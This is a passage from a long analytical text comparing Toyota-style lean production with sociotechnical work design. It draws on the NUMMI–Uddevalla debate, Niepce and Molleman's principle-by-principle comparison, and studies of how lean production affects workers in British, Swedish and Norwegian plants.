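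Buffers also give a group some control over its pace. Suppose a group with a takt of 60 seconds can finish its work on each car in 50. If enough cars are waiting before its section and there is room for ten finished cars after it, the group can complete 60 cars in 50 minutes while the next section takes only 50 of them. The group is then ten cars ahead and can rest for ten minutes. The rotating crew in Durham used a similar margin when it kept one coal face slightly ahead of the other.

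Without a buffer, the same group finishes a car in 50 seconds and waits ten seconds for the next. It cannot save up these waits for a longer break, and because the waits count as muda (waste), managers may fill them with another task. Every approved improvement goes onto the standard work chart, so workers cannot easily use a quicker method to gain time for themselves. Takt time fixes how fast a lean team works, and the sequence of cars or cards fixes what it makes next. Members can still rotate jobs, stop the line and propose changes to the method.

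Volvo's Uddevalla plant gave its groups far more freedom. A team of ten assembled whole cars on stationary platforms and could set its own pace as long as it finished four cars a day. Each worker went several hours before repeating the same operations, compared with about a minute on a lean line.

### Toyota's system and the lean label

Many organisations now call their methods lean. The Open University's *The machine still changing the world* mentions hospitals, local councils, police services and universities. The American health-care organisation ThedaCare uses jidoka to stop a failing process before it harms anyone. The word "lean" has no single agreed meaning. In *The Lean Manufacturing Enterprise*, Paez, Dewees and colleagues (2004) found that writers treated lean as a philosophy, a form of organisation or a set of techniques. They point out that Toyota developed particular practices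 by trial and error, without first setting out a general theory.

Toyota says its system is based on making work easier for workers, but Ohno could be much harsher. Hampson quotes an interview in which Ohno said that when he found a job running efficiently, he would tell people to try it with half the men, and later with half of those. Hampson argues that the word "lean" drew attention to this side of the system and away from levelling production and avoiding overburden, which limit how far a factory can cut. Toyota itself counts giving a team more work than it can sustain as a form of waste. Hampson sees real Toyota plants as a compromise between cutting workers and limiting the load on those who remain.

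Some firms use the label "lean" for plain cost-cutting. Suppose two factories each reduce a stock of 35 parts to 20, and production stops more often as a result. In the first, a team leader answers each call for help, engineers repair the machine that caused the delay, and deliveries become fast enough for the smaller stock. The second has also cut its team leaders and maintenance staff to save money, so nobody has time to find the causes, and workers work overtime to build the cars lost to stoppages. Both factories could report lower stock and call the change lean.

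Womack and colleagues found that several of General Motors' showcase plants in America had a new team contract and all the formal elements of lean production, but little teamwork and very low morale. Ford had kept its old union contract, with narrow job assignments and no formal teams, yet its workers ignored the job boundaries and helped one another. They trusted their managers and believed that cooperation could protect their jobs, while the General Motors workers expected many of their plants to close whatever they did. Womack and colleagues thought that a lean factory would slip back into mass production if managers stopped meeting their obligations to workers. *The Lean principle respect for people as respect for craftsmanship* reports that attempts to introduce lean outside Toyota still fail more often than they succeed, and starts from the idea that a lack of respect for people is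 a major cause.

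## Does lean production deny, confirm or extend sociotechnical design?

Lean factories put people in teams, teach them several jobs and expect them to deal with faults where they arise, as the Tavistock researchers had recommended. But a lean team follows a written method at the pace of the line, whereas a self-managing group chooses its own method and, within limits, its own pace. Ben Dankbaar, one of de Sitter's co-authors, asked in the title of a 1997 article whether lean production was a "denial, confirmation or extension" of sociotechnical design. Other writers have defended each answer.

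### The case for denial

Both admirers and critics of lean production have argued that it contradicts sociotechnical design. Among the admirers, Womack and colleagues dismissed the Swedish practice of having a small group build a whole car over several hours, which they called "neocraft". They thought that bolting on many parts in a long cycle was hardly more fulfilling than bolting on a few in a short one. Craftsmen had enjoyed adjusting parts until they fitted, but accurate parts had made that skill unnecessary. Womack and colleagues also calculated that ten people who build four cars in an eight-hour day spend 20 person-hours on each, which they considered too slow to compete even with mass production. They saw lean work as more challenging because workers kept solving problems.

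If they are right, a firm has little reason to give a group long cycles, and much of sociotechnical job design is obsolete. But their point about bolts leaves out part of the purpose of long cycles. A group that builds a whole car can decide who does what, in which order and when to rest, and Emery's list of what people need from work includes an area where they make their own decisions.

Among the critics, Pruijt (2003), in *Teams between neo-Taylorism and anti-Taylorism*, agrees that the two approaches conflict but prefers the sociotechnical one. He calls lean production neo-Taylorist because it removes two costly features of Taylorism, the large number of supervisors and the rigid division of labour, but keeps the search for one best method and the close control of effort. He notes that Ohno's own book on Toyota's system never mentions teams. Dankbaar had likewise explained that "teamwork"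 in Japan meant mutual help and a sense of responsibility for the whole company. Pruijt suspects that Western authors stressed teams to make the system acceptable to a public that had read Satoshi Kamata's account of working at Toyota, which Kamata likened to "a kind of lobotomy".

In Pruijt's account, a lean team's leader is a permanent supervisor who sometimes works on the line and makes any decisions the company leaves to the team. Workers can stop the line, but he compares this to the emergency brake on a train, which hardly puts the passengers in charge. The comparison is slightly unfair, because lean workers also investigate why the line stopped, but it does show that workers who can halt a process may still have no say in its direction.

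Pruijt contrasts this with 62 projects, mainly in northern Europe, whose managers tried to move away from Taylorism with the support of employees' representatives. In many of them the leader's role rotated, and team members helped to schedule the week's work. The contrast is partly a product of his method, because he deliberately chose two models as far apart as possible. He also found that work becomes more intense in both, because people who can do several jobs lose the idle moments that a rigid division of labour gave them. Of the roughly 26 projects for which he had employment figures, seven cut jobs, by an average of 27%. Kelly had made a similar complaint about sociotechnical projects in the 1970s.

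### The case for confirmation

The practices that lean production and sociotechnical design share are stronger evidence of confirmation if the two approaches developed them independently, which they probably did. STS Roundtable's *Lean Management* describes Toyota's system as the work of managers, engineers and front-line employees, with no academic theory behind it. A report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2009) suggests instead that American quality experts such as W. Edwards Deming took ideas about group work to Japan from projects at General Motors and Ford. But those projects date from the 1970s, and Toyota had worked out its main principles by the early 1960s.

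Control at source is a good example of agreement between lean production and sociotechnical design. Cherns published the principle in 1976, when few Western readers knew much about Toyota, and Ohno's workers were already stopping the line to deal with faults. Clegg's principle that a system should make problems visible looks even more like lean practice, but it is weaker evidence because Clegg wrote in 2000 with newer management practices in mind, after lean methods had been spreading in the West for more than a decade.

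The most developed argument that lean confirms sociotechnical design comes from the Dutch school. Christis (2011), in *De moderne sociotechniek als theoretische onderbouwing van Lean* (modern sociotechnical design as a theoretical foundation for lean), argues that the two approaches have more in common than most people, including de Sitter, think. Both first give each family of similar products its own flow, and only then hand planning, maintenance and quality checks to the teams. According to Christis, Toyota discovered by trial and error what de Sitter derived from systems theory.

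Christis and Soepenberg (2015), in *Lowlands sociotechnical design theory and lean production*, conclude that lean production is a special case of the more general Dutch theory. They think lean needs such a theory because people now apply it far outside the car factories where it developed, and a theory can help to separate what is essential to lean from what merely suits car making. Christis gives the example of a migraine clinic where different specialists work as one team on one kind of patient. Like a lean factory, the clinic has reorganised its work around a flow, but its routines have to be looser because it cannot standardise patients as a factory standardises parts.

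The evidence for this argument is mostly textbooks, which describe how lean production ought to work. Christis also admits that lean has no worked-out method for designing the control structure. The two approaches may therefore agree on how to arrange the work but not on who should run it. Mohr and van Amelsvoort (2016) express a similar reservation in *Co-Creating Humane and Innovative Organizations*, finding sociotechnical principles "alive and well" in lean thinking, though not always true to the original intent.

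### The case for extension

Most sociotechnical projects were limited to a department or a plant, while lean production also covers suppliers, customers and product design. Angelis and Johnson (2010), in *Lean and Organisational Fit*, quote Shah and Ward's definition of lean production as "an integrated socio-technical system" that aims to remove waste by reducing variability among suppliers, among customers and inside the firm. This extends the sociotechnical principle of control at source back to the supplier. In the invented pulp mill, where no group could keep rain off the supplier's logs, a lean manufacturer would treat the supplier's log yard as part of the system to improve.

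Lean production also adds a way of finding disturbances. The nine-step analysis relied on people listing them, and people overlook troubles they have grown used to. Lean managers reduce stock until something stops, which reveals problems nobody had thought to mention. Lean production may fill a gap here, since SINTEF's report criticises recent sociotechnical work for paying little attention to management, office staff or the technology itself.

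Paez and colleagues place lean production in a classification by the Norwegian researcher Herbst, who distinguished three ways to design a work organisation. Designers can specify everything, specify only what a self-regulating unit needs to function, or set initial conditions and let the design develop in use. Lean production could be an example of the third, because it relies on people to keep changing the work. That is a fair description of continuous improvement, but managers as well as workers can control how a design evolves.

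Lean production extends sociotechnical practice more than sociotechnical theory. The nine steps already told analysts to examine suppliers and users, and the Dutch school had made flow its starting point. Lean also conflicts with sociotechnical design, because a firm that adopts takt time and removes buffers takes away much of the work group's freedom.

Dankbaar concluded that lean production mainly extends the life of mass production, though it also contains building blocks for a successor. Angelis and Johnson report that he thought lean production shared only certain practices with sociotechnical design. These practices are the obvious candidates for the building blocks, and a firm could presumably use them without the rest of lean production.

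### A comparison by Cherns's principles

In a 1998 article, which SINTEF's report summarises at length, Niepce and Molleman tried to replace general judgements with a detailed comparison. They took nine principles from Cherns's 1987 revision, with human values still among them, and asked whether lean production matched each one. Compatibility has two rows in the table because they judged the use of technology separately from the way a firm carries out the design.

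| Principle | Sociotechnical design | Lean production | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Feedback helps the group to correct and redesign its work | Display boards show any shortfall against the target | Small |
| Control at source | Workers correct faults and can change some procedures and targets | Workers correct faults and can suggest changes | Small |
| Incompletion | Continual redesign, leading to richer jobs | Continual improvement by set procedures, leading to less waste | Small |
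| Support congruence | Broad training, including supervision and handling conflict; team pay | Training in the process and in solving problems; mostly individual pay | Small |
| Multifunctionality | Skills cover the group's whole task | People move between narrow tasks, sometimes in other groups | Moderate |
| Compatibility (technology) | Machines should enrich jobs | Machines should standardise work and may replace people | Moderate |
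| Compatibility (design process) | Workers take part in decisions | Experts decide after consulting workers | Large |
| Minimal critical specification | The group has a target and chooses its method | The group has a standard method and a supervisor | Large |
| Boundary location | Around each group, with few links to others | Around the whole organisation | Large |
| Human values | Mainly better work | Mainly better relations between managers and workers | Large |

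Niepce and Molleman trace the large differences to different beliefs about people. Sociotechnical designers hold that the process belongs to the workers, while lean designers give control of it to experts and procedures. But unlike Taylor, lean managers encourage workers to contribute and treat them as capable people. Niepce and Molleman suggest that good labour relations may compensate for a strict way of working.

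Their ratings are judgements, and some are open to question. They rate the difference in control at source as small, although one approach lets workers change procedures and the other lets them only suggest changes. The same difference in authority reappears under incompletion, the design process and minimal critical specification, so the number of principles on which the two approaches agree is a poor measure of how similar they are.

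The entry on pay also fits poorly with Pruijt's cases. Group bonuses were generally unpopular in the firms that tried to escape Taylorism, and several of those firms paid people for proven skills instead. Lean firms in Japan paid both group and individual bonuses.

Niepce and Molleman say that lean managers use information mainly to monitor workers, while Womack and colleagues saw the display boards at Toyota's Takaoka plant as a way for people to help one another. The same board can serve both purposes. Cherns had warned that managers who receive detailed figures on a group's work find it very hard not to interfere, so it matters who responds when a light on the board comes on.

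Finally, comparing lean production with Cherns's list means judging it by sociotechnical standards. The sociotechnical approach might have fallen short if the comparison had started from lean priorities, such as short delivery times, low stock and close ties with suppliers.

### Who writes the standard and who may change it

Most of the large differences in the table depend on who controls the working method. The sources disagree about who controls it at Toyota. Christis cites a lean textbook by Nicholas and Soni, which says that Ohno had workers write their own job descriptions and instructions, and that shop-floor teams have done so ever since. Pruijt cites Grønning's research, in which the group leader, two levels above the worker, sets the order of the operations and the time for each.

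Both could be true if workers draft a standard and the group leader approves it, which would fit Hampson's finding that a team leader or higher manager must agree to any change. Practice may also have varied between plants and decades. An observer could settle the question by watching how a standard changes in a particular factory and finding out who proposes the change, who can refuse it, and whether a worker can depart from the standard without asking.

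Nicholas and Soni distinguish Taylor's "work standards", which specialists impose more or less permanently, from lean "standard work", which is the best method a team currently knows. If something goes wrong when a worker follows standard work, the team assumes that the method may be partly to blame and revises it. Christis thinks sociotechnical designers have undervalued such routines. He compares a good one to a piano score with the fingering marked, which lets the pianist concentrate on the music. His defence of routines works if workers can change them.

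It also matters what happens to the time that a better method saves. In an invented example, eight people on a line with a takt of 60 seconds each have 54 seconds of work per car, 432 seconds in all. They then save three seconds per job, which cuts the total to 408 seconds. Seven people can now do the work, and a lean manager would probably move the eighth elsewhere. Each of the remaining seven would have about 58 seconds of work per car, so their spare time would shrink from six seconds to less than two despite the better methods. If a self-managing group kept its eighth member, each member would have nine spare seconds per car, or more than an hour over a shift of 450 cars, but the firm would be paying eight people for work that seven could do.

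Niepce and Molleman similarly write that continuous improvement in lean production aims to reduce staff and slack, while redesign in the sociotechnical tradition aims at richer jobs. Pruijt also reports a harsher version from Grønning's research, in which managers set workloads at 100 to 110% of capacity, making overtime necessary. When improvements reduced the overtime, managers raised the load again.

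Adler and Cole make a serious argument for common standards, which Pruijt quotes: "you cannot diffuse what you have not standardized". If ten teams each do a job in their own way, an improvement in one may be useless to the others, or they may never hear about it. Pruijt accepts that learning between teams is difficult for self-managing groups, but he doubts that there is always one best method. At the Dutch shipyard IHC, one team ignored the official scheme. It chose no coordinator, skipped the training courses and kept one man who did nothing but remove burrs, the rough edges left on cut metal. It performed about as well as another team in the same workshop that followed the whole scheme.

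A comparison of two teams can't show that methods never matter, and fitting out a ship varies far more than assembling a car. Christis mentions a compromise in which a firm gives teams a common standard but lets them depart from it to try something new, as long as somebody collects and compares the results. This keeps the advantage of shared methods and lets workers do more than suggest changes. The firm would have to accept some variation and some failed experiments, which is easier where a mistake wastes a few minutes than where it endangers someone.

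### What happens to the buffers

On a line without buffers, the eight-person group could not use its spare hour, because the time would come in nine-second gaps. Managers in Pruijt's anti-Taylorist cases therefore introduced buffers to make autonomy possible, whereas lean managers remove them to expose problems. Christis describes a lean factory as deliberately vulnerable to catastrophe, so that people have to deal with a disturbance at once and examine the routine that allowed it.

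Advocates of lean production and of sociotechnical design both reject the large stocks that pile up between specialised departments, but they disagree about small buffers between groups within one flow. On a 60-second takt, a buffer of ten finished cars between two groups gives them ten minutes of freedom from each other's pace, but up to ten faulty cars can build up each time a fault slips through. The buffer does little harm if the first group checks its own work well, but a lot if faults are frequent and expensive to repair.

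It is less clear that a factory needs the threat of a stoppage to learn. A group could keep its buffer of ten cars, record every interruption and set aside an hour a week to remove the most common cause. Lean managers would reply, plausibly, that people put off problems that cause no immediate trouble. A factory could test this by giving similar sections buffers of different sizes and comparing how many causes of stoppages each removes in a year.

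Buffers also affect how far a problem spreads. Niepce and Molleman observe that removing them makes every group depend on the others, which is why they put the important boundary in a lean factory around the whole organisation. Sociotechnical designers try to reduce the links between groups so that each can run its own affairs. The Dutch method partly solves this, because parallel streams stop a problem with one product from disturbing the others, but it does not settle how much stock to allow between two groups in the same stream. Toyota's Kyushu plant has buffers between its short lines, which suggests that even lean producers do not think having no buffer stock is always best.

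### Facts, values and the meaning of "lean"

Some of the disagreement comes from people looking at different parts of the work. Rask and Johansson, in *Similarities and Differences between Lean Production, Tayloristic and Socio-Technical Systems*, distinguish two ways of dividing work, both of which Taylor used. Vertical division separates production from supporting tasks such as maintenance, quality and planning, while horizontal division splits production itself into small operations. By their reading of the basic texts, lean production strongly reverses the vertical division but accepts some of the horizontal, and sociotechnical design mainly reverses the horizontal. A lean worker who checks quality and maintains a machine, but repeats the same minute of assembly, therefore has a job that is enlarged vertically but still fragmented horizontally.

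Autonomy is similarly ambiguous. Angelis and Johnson report that de Treville and Antonakis distinguish choice, which lean work restricts, from accountability, which it increases. A lean team can therefore have more responsibility than before but less freedom.

Angelis and Johnson note that researchers have no agreed definition of lean production. Hopp and Spearman define it as making goods or services with the least cost for excess stock, time and capacity. This definition doesn't cover teams, so a self-managing group could meet it. Womack and colleagues include teams and mutual obligation in their account, and Pruijt judges lean by what Japanese car makers did. A finding that lean production contradicts sociotechnical design may therefore apply to only one of these versions.

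Studies of individual workplaces support this caution. *Not so different altogether* examines a process-industry company whose own production system drew on lean ideas. The changes gave employees extensive choice in their work and gave each manager many people to oversee, both of which are typical of sociotechnical design. Continuous processes may have helped, since their operators rarely have a one-minute cycle to standardise. In *Characteristics of work organization in lean production and sociotechnical systems*, Niepce and Molleman (1996) found a plant that mixed the two approaches but was closer to lean. They expected it to stay that way, mainly because of the nature of its work processes.

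People could agree on the facts and the definition and still disagree about values. Suppose everyone accepted that a lean plant needed fewer hours per car and that its workers had less say over their jobs. Someone who thinks the process belongs to the workers could still choose differently from someone who thinks it belongs to the firm. Joint optimisation cannot settle the disagreement because it has no agreed measure.

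Self-management is not always the more humane choice. *Teamwork and morality* (2000) compares the moral results of the two approaches, finds shortcomings in both, and concludes that their value depends on where a firm uses them. Pruijt's cases show how self-management can go wrong. Works councils opposed group bonuses because they feared that teams would push out weaker workers. At the German container maker Rietbergwerke, members took turns as coordinator, and those who had suffered from an unpopular decision retaliated when their turn came. Cliques took the best work. After years of this, the firm brought back foremen with the works council's agreement, and according to one manager the former coordinators were relieved.

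Hampson argues that unions and labour regulation partly determine how real Toyota plants balance cutting staff against avoiding overload. A union that can refuse an excessive workload may protect workers better than a team with no power outside its own section.

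## Evidence from factories on output and working conditions

The main test of the dispute between lean production and sociotechnical design became a comparison of two car plants: NUMMI in California, which Toyota ran for itself and General Motors, and Volvo's plant at Uddevalla in Sweden. Paul Adler and Robert Cole compared them in "Designed for Learning" (*MIT Sloan Management Review*, 1993). They concluded that NUMMI was far more efficient and its jobs were acceptable, but that Uddevalla was a more desirable place to work. Christian Berggren, who had evaluated Volvo's plants for a Swedish research institute, disputed the comparison in the journal's "Point/Counterpoint" in 1994. Sandberg's *Enriching Production* (1995) reprints the 1993 article, along with a longer account by Berggren and a reply to him by Adler and Cole.

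### A one-minute job and a two-hour job

A NUMMI team had four or five workers and a leader, and each worker repeated a task about every 60 seconds. The teams worked in sequence along a line with very little stock between them. Workers learned to time their own jobs with a stopwatch, compare methods and write down the best one, which managers and engineers then had to accept. Teams also checked quality, did preventive maintenance and planned their own job rotation. Adler and Cole called this "democratic Taylorism".

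At full strength, the Uddevalla plant had 48 teams of about ten people. Each team built whole cars, without an assembly line, from parts that automatic vehicles delivered. Teams chose their new members, decided on overtime and often took turns as leader. They had no supervisor, and a worker's pay rose with each proven skill.

| | NUMMI | Uddevalla |
|---|---|---|
| Work cycle | about 60 seconds | about 2 hours |
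| Hours per car | 20.8 (1986) | 50 in a press report, about 40 by the plant manager's account (1991) |
| Problems customers reported per 100 cars | 93 (1991), 83 (1992) | 124 (1992) |
| Absence | 3% | 22% (1990) |
| Job satisfaction | 90% satisfied or very satisfied (1991) | similar to Volvo's conventional Gothenburg plant (1992) |

The figures on absence and satisfaction are weak evidence for comparing the two designs. Uddevalla's 22% absence rate combines sick leave (12%) with long-term disability (10%). Swedish sick pay was also far more generous than American, and NUMMI was strict about attendance. The Gothenburg plant, also in Sweden, is a better comparison. Adler and Cole report that absence at Uddevalla was half that at Gothenburg, though Berggren later found only a small difference. NUMMI's satisfaction figures come from the company's own surveys. Most of its first workers had lost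 jobs at General Motors, so they were probably comparing NUMMI with their old factory or with unemployment. Uddevalla's managers said their workers had expected more.

Adler and Cole attributed NUMMI's lead in labour hours per car to organisational learning, meaning improvements that the whole factory keeps rather than skills that individuals acquire. A NUMMI worker repeated the job 450 times in a shift of seven and a half hours, so a six-second delay lengthened the cycle by a tenth and the team soon noticed it. An Uddevalla worker repeated the job about four times a shift, and a six-second delay went unnoticed in two hours of work. In 1991 Uddevalla had no detailed documents showing how to do each task or how long it should take, so a team that found a quicker method had no easy way to pass it on.

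### Berggren's reply

Berggren accepted that NUMMI needed far fewer hours, but denied that this showed a difference in learning. Toyota's cars were easier to build. Adler and Cole's own notes cite a ranking of car makers by ease of manufacture in which Toyota came first and Volvo fifteenth. According to a Swedish study from 1990, Volvo's body parts were also about ten times less precise than Toyota's, which made assembly slower. Uddevalla was using only half the capacity of its single shift in 1991 and 1992. NUMMI had also taken over a system that Toyota had refined for decades, while Uddevalla was still inventing its own.

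He argued that learning should be measured by the rate of improvement. In its first year, Uddevalla needed 70 hours per car, counting materials handling and maintenance but not salaried staff. This fell to 59 hours at the end of 1990 and then by about an hour a month, to 36 in late October 1992. Defects per car fell by 27% during 1992. In the American customer survey for that model year, Uddevalla's cars had 124 problems per 100 cars, compared with 83 for NUMMI's and 144 for the same model from Gothenburg.

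Uddevalla also did well on measures other than hours per car. When introducing a new model, it spent 40% as much per car on retraining as Gothenburg and returned to normal output in half the time, although long cycles might give each worker more to relearn. Berggren attributes this to workers' understanding of the whole car, which let them quickly see what had changed.

Parallel teams could also build cars in any order, whereas an assembly line has trouble when several cars with many extras arrive in a row. By November 1992, 70% of Uddevalla's cars were built to customers' orders, twice Gothenburg's share. A car built to a forecast took about ten weeks longer to reach its buyer. At a capital cost of 100 kronor a day, the delay cost 7,000 kronor per car, equal to 35 hours of assembly labour at 200 kronor an hour. Part of the saving from building to order came from a new ordering system, which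 Gothenburg was also beginning to adopt, rather than from the teams.

### The rejoinder

Adler and Cole responded by adjusting the hours to make them comparable. With help from John Paul MacDuffie, who worked on the survey behind *The Machine That Changed the World*, they removed salaried staff, welding and painting from the survey's averages. They then subtracted 3.6 hours from Uddevalla's 36 to account for extra tasks and the Volvo's size and options, and another 20% for absence.

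| Plants | Adjusted assembly hours per car |
|---|---|
| Japanese luxury cars, 1989 | 9.1 |
| European volume cars, 1989 | 19.2 |
| Uddevalla, September 1992 | 25.9 |
| European luxury cars, 1989 | 30.8 |
| Uddevalla's target for mid-1993 | 17.1 |

These estimates are rough and don't account for the plant being half empty. But if a quarter of Uddevalla's hours were fixed, doubling its output would have cut its hours per car only from 25.9 to about 22.7, two and a half times the Japanese figure. Ease of assembly and the precision of parts might explain much of the remaining gap, though nobody has measured how much. However, the table casts doubt on the claim by Womack and colleagues that Uddevalla could not compete even with mass production. Its adjusted hours were lower than the average for European luxury cars, although Adler and Cole thought the Volvo was closer to a volume car.

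They agreed that Uddevalla had improved greatly. But any new plant improves quickly, and the staff knew they had little time to prove themselves, so the pace might not have lasted. If the time needed to build a car had kept falling by an hour a month, it would have reached zero in three years, so the improvement had to slow at some point. Nobody can know whether it would have slowed at 25 hours or at 15.

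Uddevalla was also changing its methods while it was improving fastest. In mid-1992 a new manager reduced the hierarchy to two levels and had the engineers spend half their time building cars with the teams. That autumn the plant started a kaizen programme, and the engineers helped spread the best methods from team to team. Berggren took the results as proof that self-managing groups could support organisational learning. Adler and Cole could fairly reply that the plant had made its best progress after adopting some of what they recommended, though it had kept its long work cycles. The evidence from the last months of 1992 therefore best supports a mixture of the two approaches.

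Berggren also doubted that small improvements by line workers explained much of Japan's lead. A manager at Mitsubishi's Mizushima plant told him that half of its productivity gains in the 1980s had come from designs that were easier to make, 30% from automation and only 20% from kaizen, in which specialised teams played the main part. This is one manager's estimate from a company other than Toyota, but if Toyota's experience was similar, the one-minute cycle may matter less to NUMMI's performance than Adler and Cole believed.

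### Why Uddevalla's closure does not settle the matter

Comparing Volvo's plants with each other avoids most of the problems with the NUMMI comparison, because they built similar cars from the same company's parts. Uddevalla caught up with the Gothenburg assembly line in hours per car in mid-1991. It fell behind early in 1992, after Gothenburg cut its surplus staff, but had caught up again by autumn.

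Volvo's third Swedish plant, at Kalmar, did better than either. It opened in 1974 with separate carriers instead of a continuous conveyor, moving cars between about twenty sections with buffers between them. At first it needed as many hours per car as Gothenburg, but by 1984 it needed 25% fewer, and it kept that lead. Sandberg notes that its managers had by then turned from motivating workers to raising the intensity of work, so some of the gain probably came from greater effort.

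Volvo announced in November 1992 that it would close its small plants at Uddevalla and Kalmar. Uddevalla stopped production in 1993 and Kalmar in 1994. Sales of Volvo's large cars had fallen from 280,000 in 1989 to 200,000 in 1992, and its plants in Gothenburg and in Ghent, Belgium, could together build 300,000. Uddevalla and Kalmar did only final assembly, and car bodies had to travel 100 kilometres from Gothenburg to Uddevalla. Renault, then a major shareholder, was pressing Volvo to remove spare capacity. Unions in Gothenburg supported the closures to protect their own members' jobs.

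Volvo expected to save 350 million kronor a year by closing the plants. Berggren attributes 100 million of that to accounting, because Volvo wrote off the plants' value at once instead of over several years. Uddevalla's representatives on the company's study team estimated that closing their plant would save 50 million. They had an interest in a low figure, but Adler and Cole also wrote that poor performance was not why Volvo was closing the plants.

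The closure does show how much the design depended on the labour market. Volvo planned Uddevalla when unemployment in Sweden was below 3% and few people wanted to work on an assembly line. By 1992 the country was in deep recession, and Volvo no longer had trouble recruiting, even in Gothenburg. One Volvo executive told Adler and Cole that the company would not have built Uddevalla under the new conditions. In January 1995 Volvo announced plans to make convertibles and coupés there with whole-car teams. By 2007 the Italian firm Pininfarina was building a Volvo convertible at the plant, but on a flow system.

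### How lean production affects workers

NUMMI's good relations with its workforce were not typical of Japanese-style plants in North America. Mazda's plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, also had a union and used the same production concepts, but a personnel manager there told Berggren in 1993 that the workforce was very unhappy.

General Motors and Suzuki jointly owned CAMI, another unionised plant of this kind, which opened in Ingersoll, Ontario, in 1989. James Rinehart, Christopher Huxley and David Robertson surveyed and interviewed its workers repeatedly for their 1997 book *Just Another Car Factory?*. They found that early enthusiasm for the company's promises of teamwork and empowerment gave way to disillusion. In 1992 the workers went on strike for five weeks. The Canadian Auto Workers union took part in the research, which could have influenced the questions, but that would not explain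 the strike.

Studies of single plants cannot easily show whether lean production caused the discontent or merely failed to relieve it. *Longitudinal effects of lean production on employee outcomes* (Parker, 2003) has the best design for answering that question. Parker followed 368 employees of a British company for three years, during which different groups experienced one of three lean practices, namely lean teams, assembly lines, or formal rules for the flow of work. All three groups ended up worse off, while a comparison group showed no such decline. The assembly-line workers fared worst. They lost commitment to the company and confidence in their ability to take on a wider role, and more of them showed signs of job-related depression.

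Parker traced at least part of the harm to changes in the jobs, which workers felt gave them less autonomy, fewer chances to use their skills and less say in decisions. Parker did not assign people to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and everyone worked for one firm. But measuring people before and after a change is much more informative than surveying a lean plant once. Another before-and-after study, Jackson and Martin's *Impact of just-in-time on job content, employee attitudes and well-being*, found that just-in-time production reduced workers' control over the timing of their work and increased the pressure to produce. Both effects are to be expected when managers remove the buffers that let a group get ahead of the line.

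Conti and colleagues (2006) surveyed 1,391 assembly workers at 21 British manufacturing sites about lean production and stress. The effects were mostly negative, but they depended on how managers designed and ran the system. Workers who had been involved in introducing it reported less stress. A single survey cannot show whether involvement reduced stress or whether managers found it easier to involve workers in plants where relations were already good.

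Hasle and colleagues' (2012) review of 38 studies, summarised in *Experiences from Implementation of Lean Production* (Oudhuis and Tengblad, 2013), also found mixed but mostly unfavourable effects on workers. Workers in lean systems commonly had less control over their methods and timing, heavier workloads and more stress. But some studies found benefits, particularly where employees had helped to introduce the changes. Of the 38 studies, 31 came from the United States and Canada, and 13 covered the car industry, so the review provides less evidence about other countries and industries.

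Researchers are still trying to establish how lean production affects workers. Dos Santos Bento and Tontini (2024), in *The effect of lean manufacturing practices on employees' well-being*, set out to test whether lean practices affect satisfaction, commitment and involvement by changing job characteristics. Parker's results suggest that they do, at least in part.

### Three Swedish engineering plants

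Sweden is an unusual place to study lean production because many of its factories adopted it after years of sociotechnical design. Oudhuis and Tengblad studied three engineering plants that had made this change, which they called East, West and North. East had 1,700 employees and the others about 300 each.

At the East plant, workers in partly self-managing teams had each spent up to a week building a complete product. After a Japanese firm bought it, the plant moved in stages to a line with cycles of 6 to 25 minutes, small buffers and daily targets. Productivity and profits rose, the workplace became tidier, and managers dealt with faults faster. But workers lost much of their influence, and only one in seven had a chance to rotate jobs. One worker described himself as "just a brick in the game" and said he cared less about the work than before.

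At West, the self-managing teams had ordered materials, planned overtime and worked closely with the product designers. The production engineering manager credited them with large gains in efficiency and quality, made without changing how they built the product. But managers felt they had lost control of the plant, and its head gave this as a main reason for introducing lean production. Productivity and quality rose again afterwards, and most workers were satisfied with their conditions. The union's vice-chairman said the plant could have achieved the same results with its old organisation, because the new line needed more people.

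North's head office ordered every plant to adopt the same lean system. North made about 3,000 vehicles a year, roughly fourteen per working day, in more than 250 variants. Managers introduced a fixed takt but soon stopped enforcing it, because a station that fell five or ten minutes behind could hold up the whole line, sometimes for up to an hour. Engineers based the standard work sheets on a film of one person assembling one variant. The sheets cost too much to keep up to date, and workers ended up ignoring them.

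Oudhuis and Tengblad conclude that lean production did not increase commitment or the capacity for change in these plants. Their evidence is strongest for East, where they held 28 interviews, many of them with workers. At each of the other two plants, they interviewed six managers and union representatives, although they also carried out surveys. They give no output figures from before and after the changes.

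The new jobs still had much longer cycles than NUMMI's, at 41 to 82 minutes in North and 30 to 45 in West. Swedish workers were giving up jobs that had included planning, purchasing and contact with designers, whereas most NUMMI workers had come from a conventional General Motors line. Their previous jobs may therefore partly explain why some workers were satisfied and others disappointed.

### Lean production at a silicon furnace

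Lean production had the opposite effect on workers' freedom at Elkem, a Norwegian company studied in *Not so different altogether*. Elkem makes silicon in large furnaces. About twenty years before the study, it began building its own production system from lean ideas. Researchers interviewed 16 managers and 15 operators at two plants and watched them work for nine days, including night shifts.

Elkem moves material just in time, as Toyota does, but with machines. Operators spend 60 to 70% of their time watching measurements such as temperature, humidity and gas concentration, and act when one drifts. They follow standard procedures for routine tasks. No procedure could cover every disturbance in a furnace, because the causes interact in complicated ways, so operators decide for themselves how much raw material to add and call an engineer only for bigger problems. They have no supervisor on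 the shop floor, and one operator said that several days could pass before he saw his team leader.

At one of the plants, 80 of the 105 operators had volunteered for groups that looked for ways to make the furnaces more stable. The groups used lean problem-solving methods, but the operators gained directly from the results, since a stable furnace meant a quieter shift. On a car line, by contrast, an improvement that saves three seconds may lead managers to give each worker more to do.

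Operators at Elkem said their work was less intense than it had been fifteen years earlier. It is unclear how much of this change was due to lean production, because the study had no comparison plant and sensors and automation had transformed the job over the same period. Lean production also doesn't fully explain the operators' freedom, since Elkem had deliberately combined it with Norwegian ideas about self-managing groups and had removed supervisors as a matter of policy.

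### Process, unions or managers

The kind of work explains much of the difference between these cases. A standard method takes much more freedom from an assembly worker, who mainly repeats a task, than from a furnace operator, who mainly deals with disturbances. Hekneby, Benders and Ingvaldsen, who studied Elkem, expect lean and sociotechnical design to lead to similar jobs where automation is high and most tasks are not routine. Parker's study offers some support, since the people on assembly lines suffered most within a single firm. North's troubles also fit this explanation, because a method developed for hundreds of similar cars a day did not suit fourteen varied vehicles.

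Hampson argues that where unions are strong enough for workers to refuse overtime at short notice, the firm has a reason to plan production more evenly. Adler and Cole likewise thought that lean plants without strong, independent unions risked becoming harsher and less productive. At NUMMI, the union negotiated clear criteria for choosing team leaders after workers complained of favouritism.

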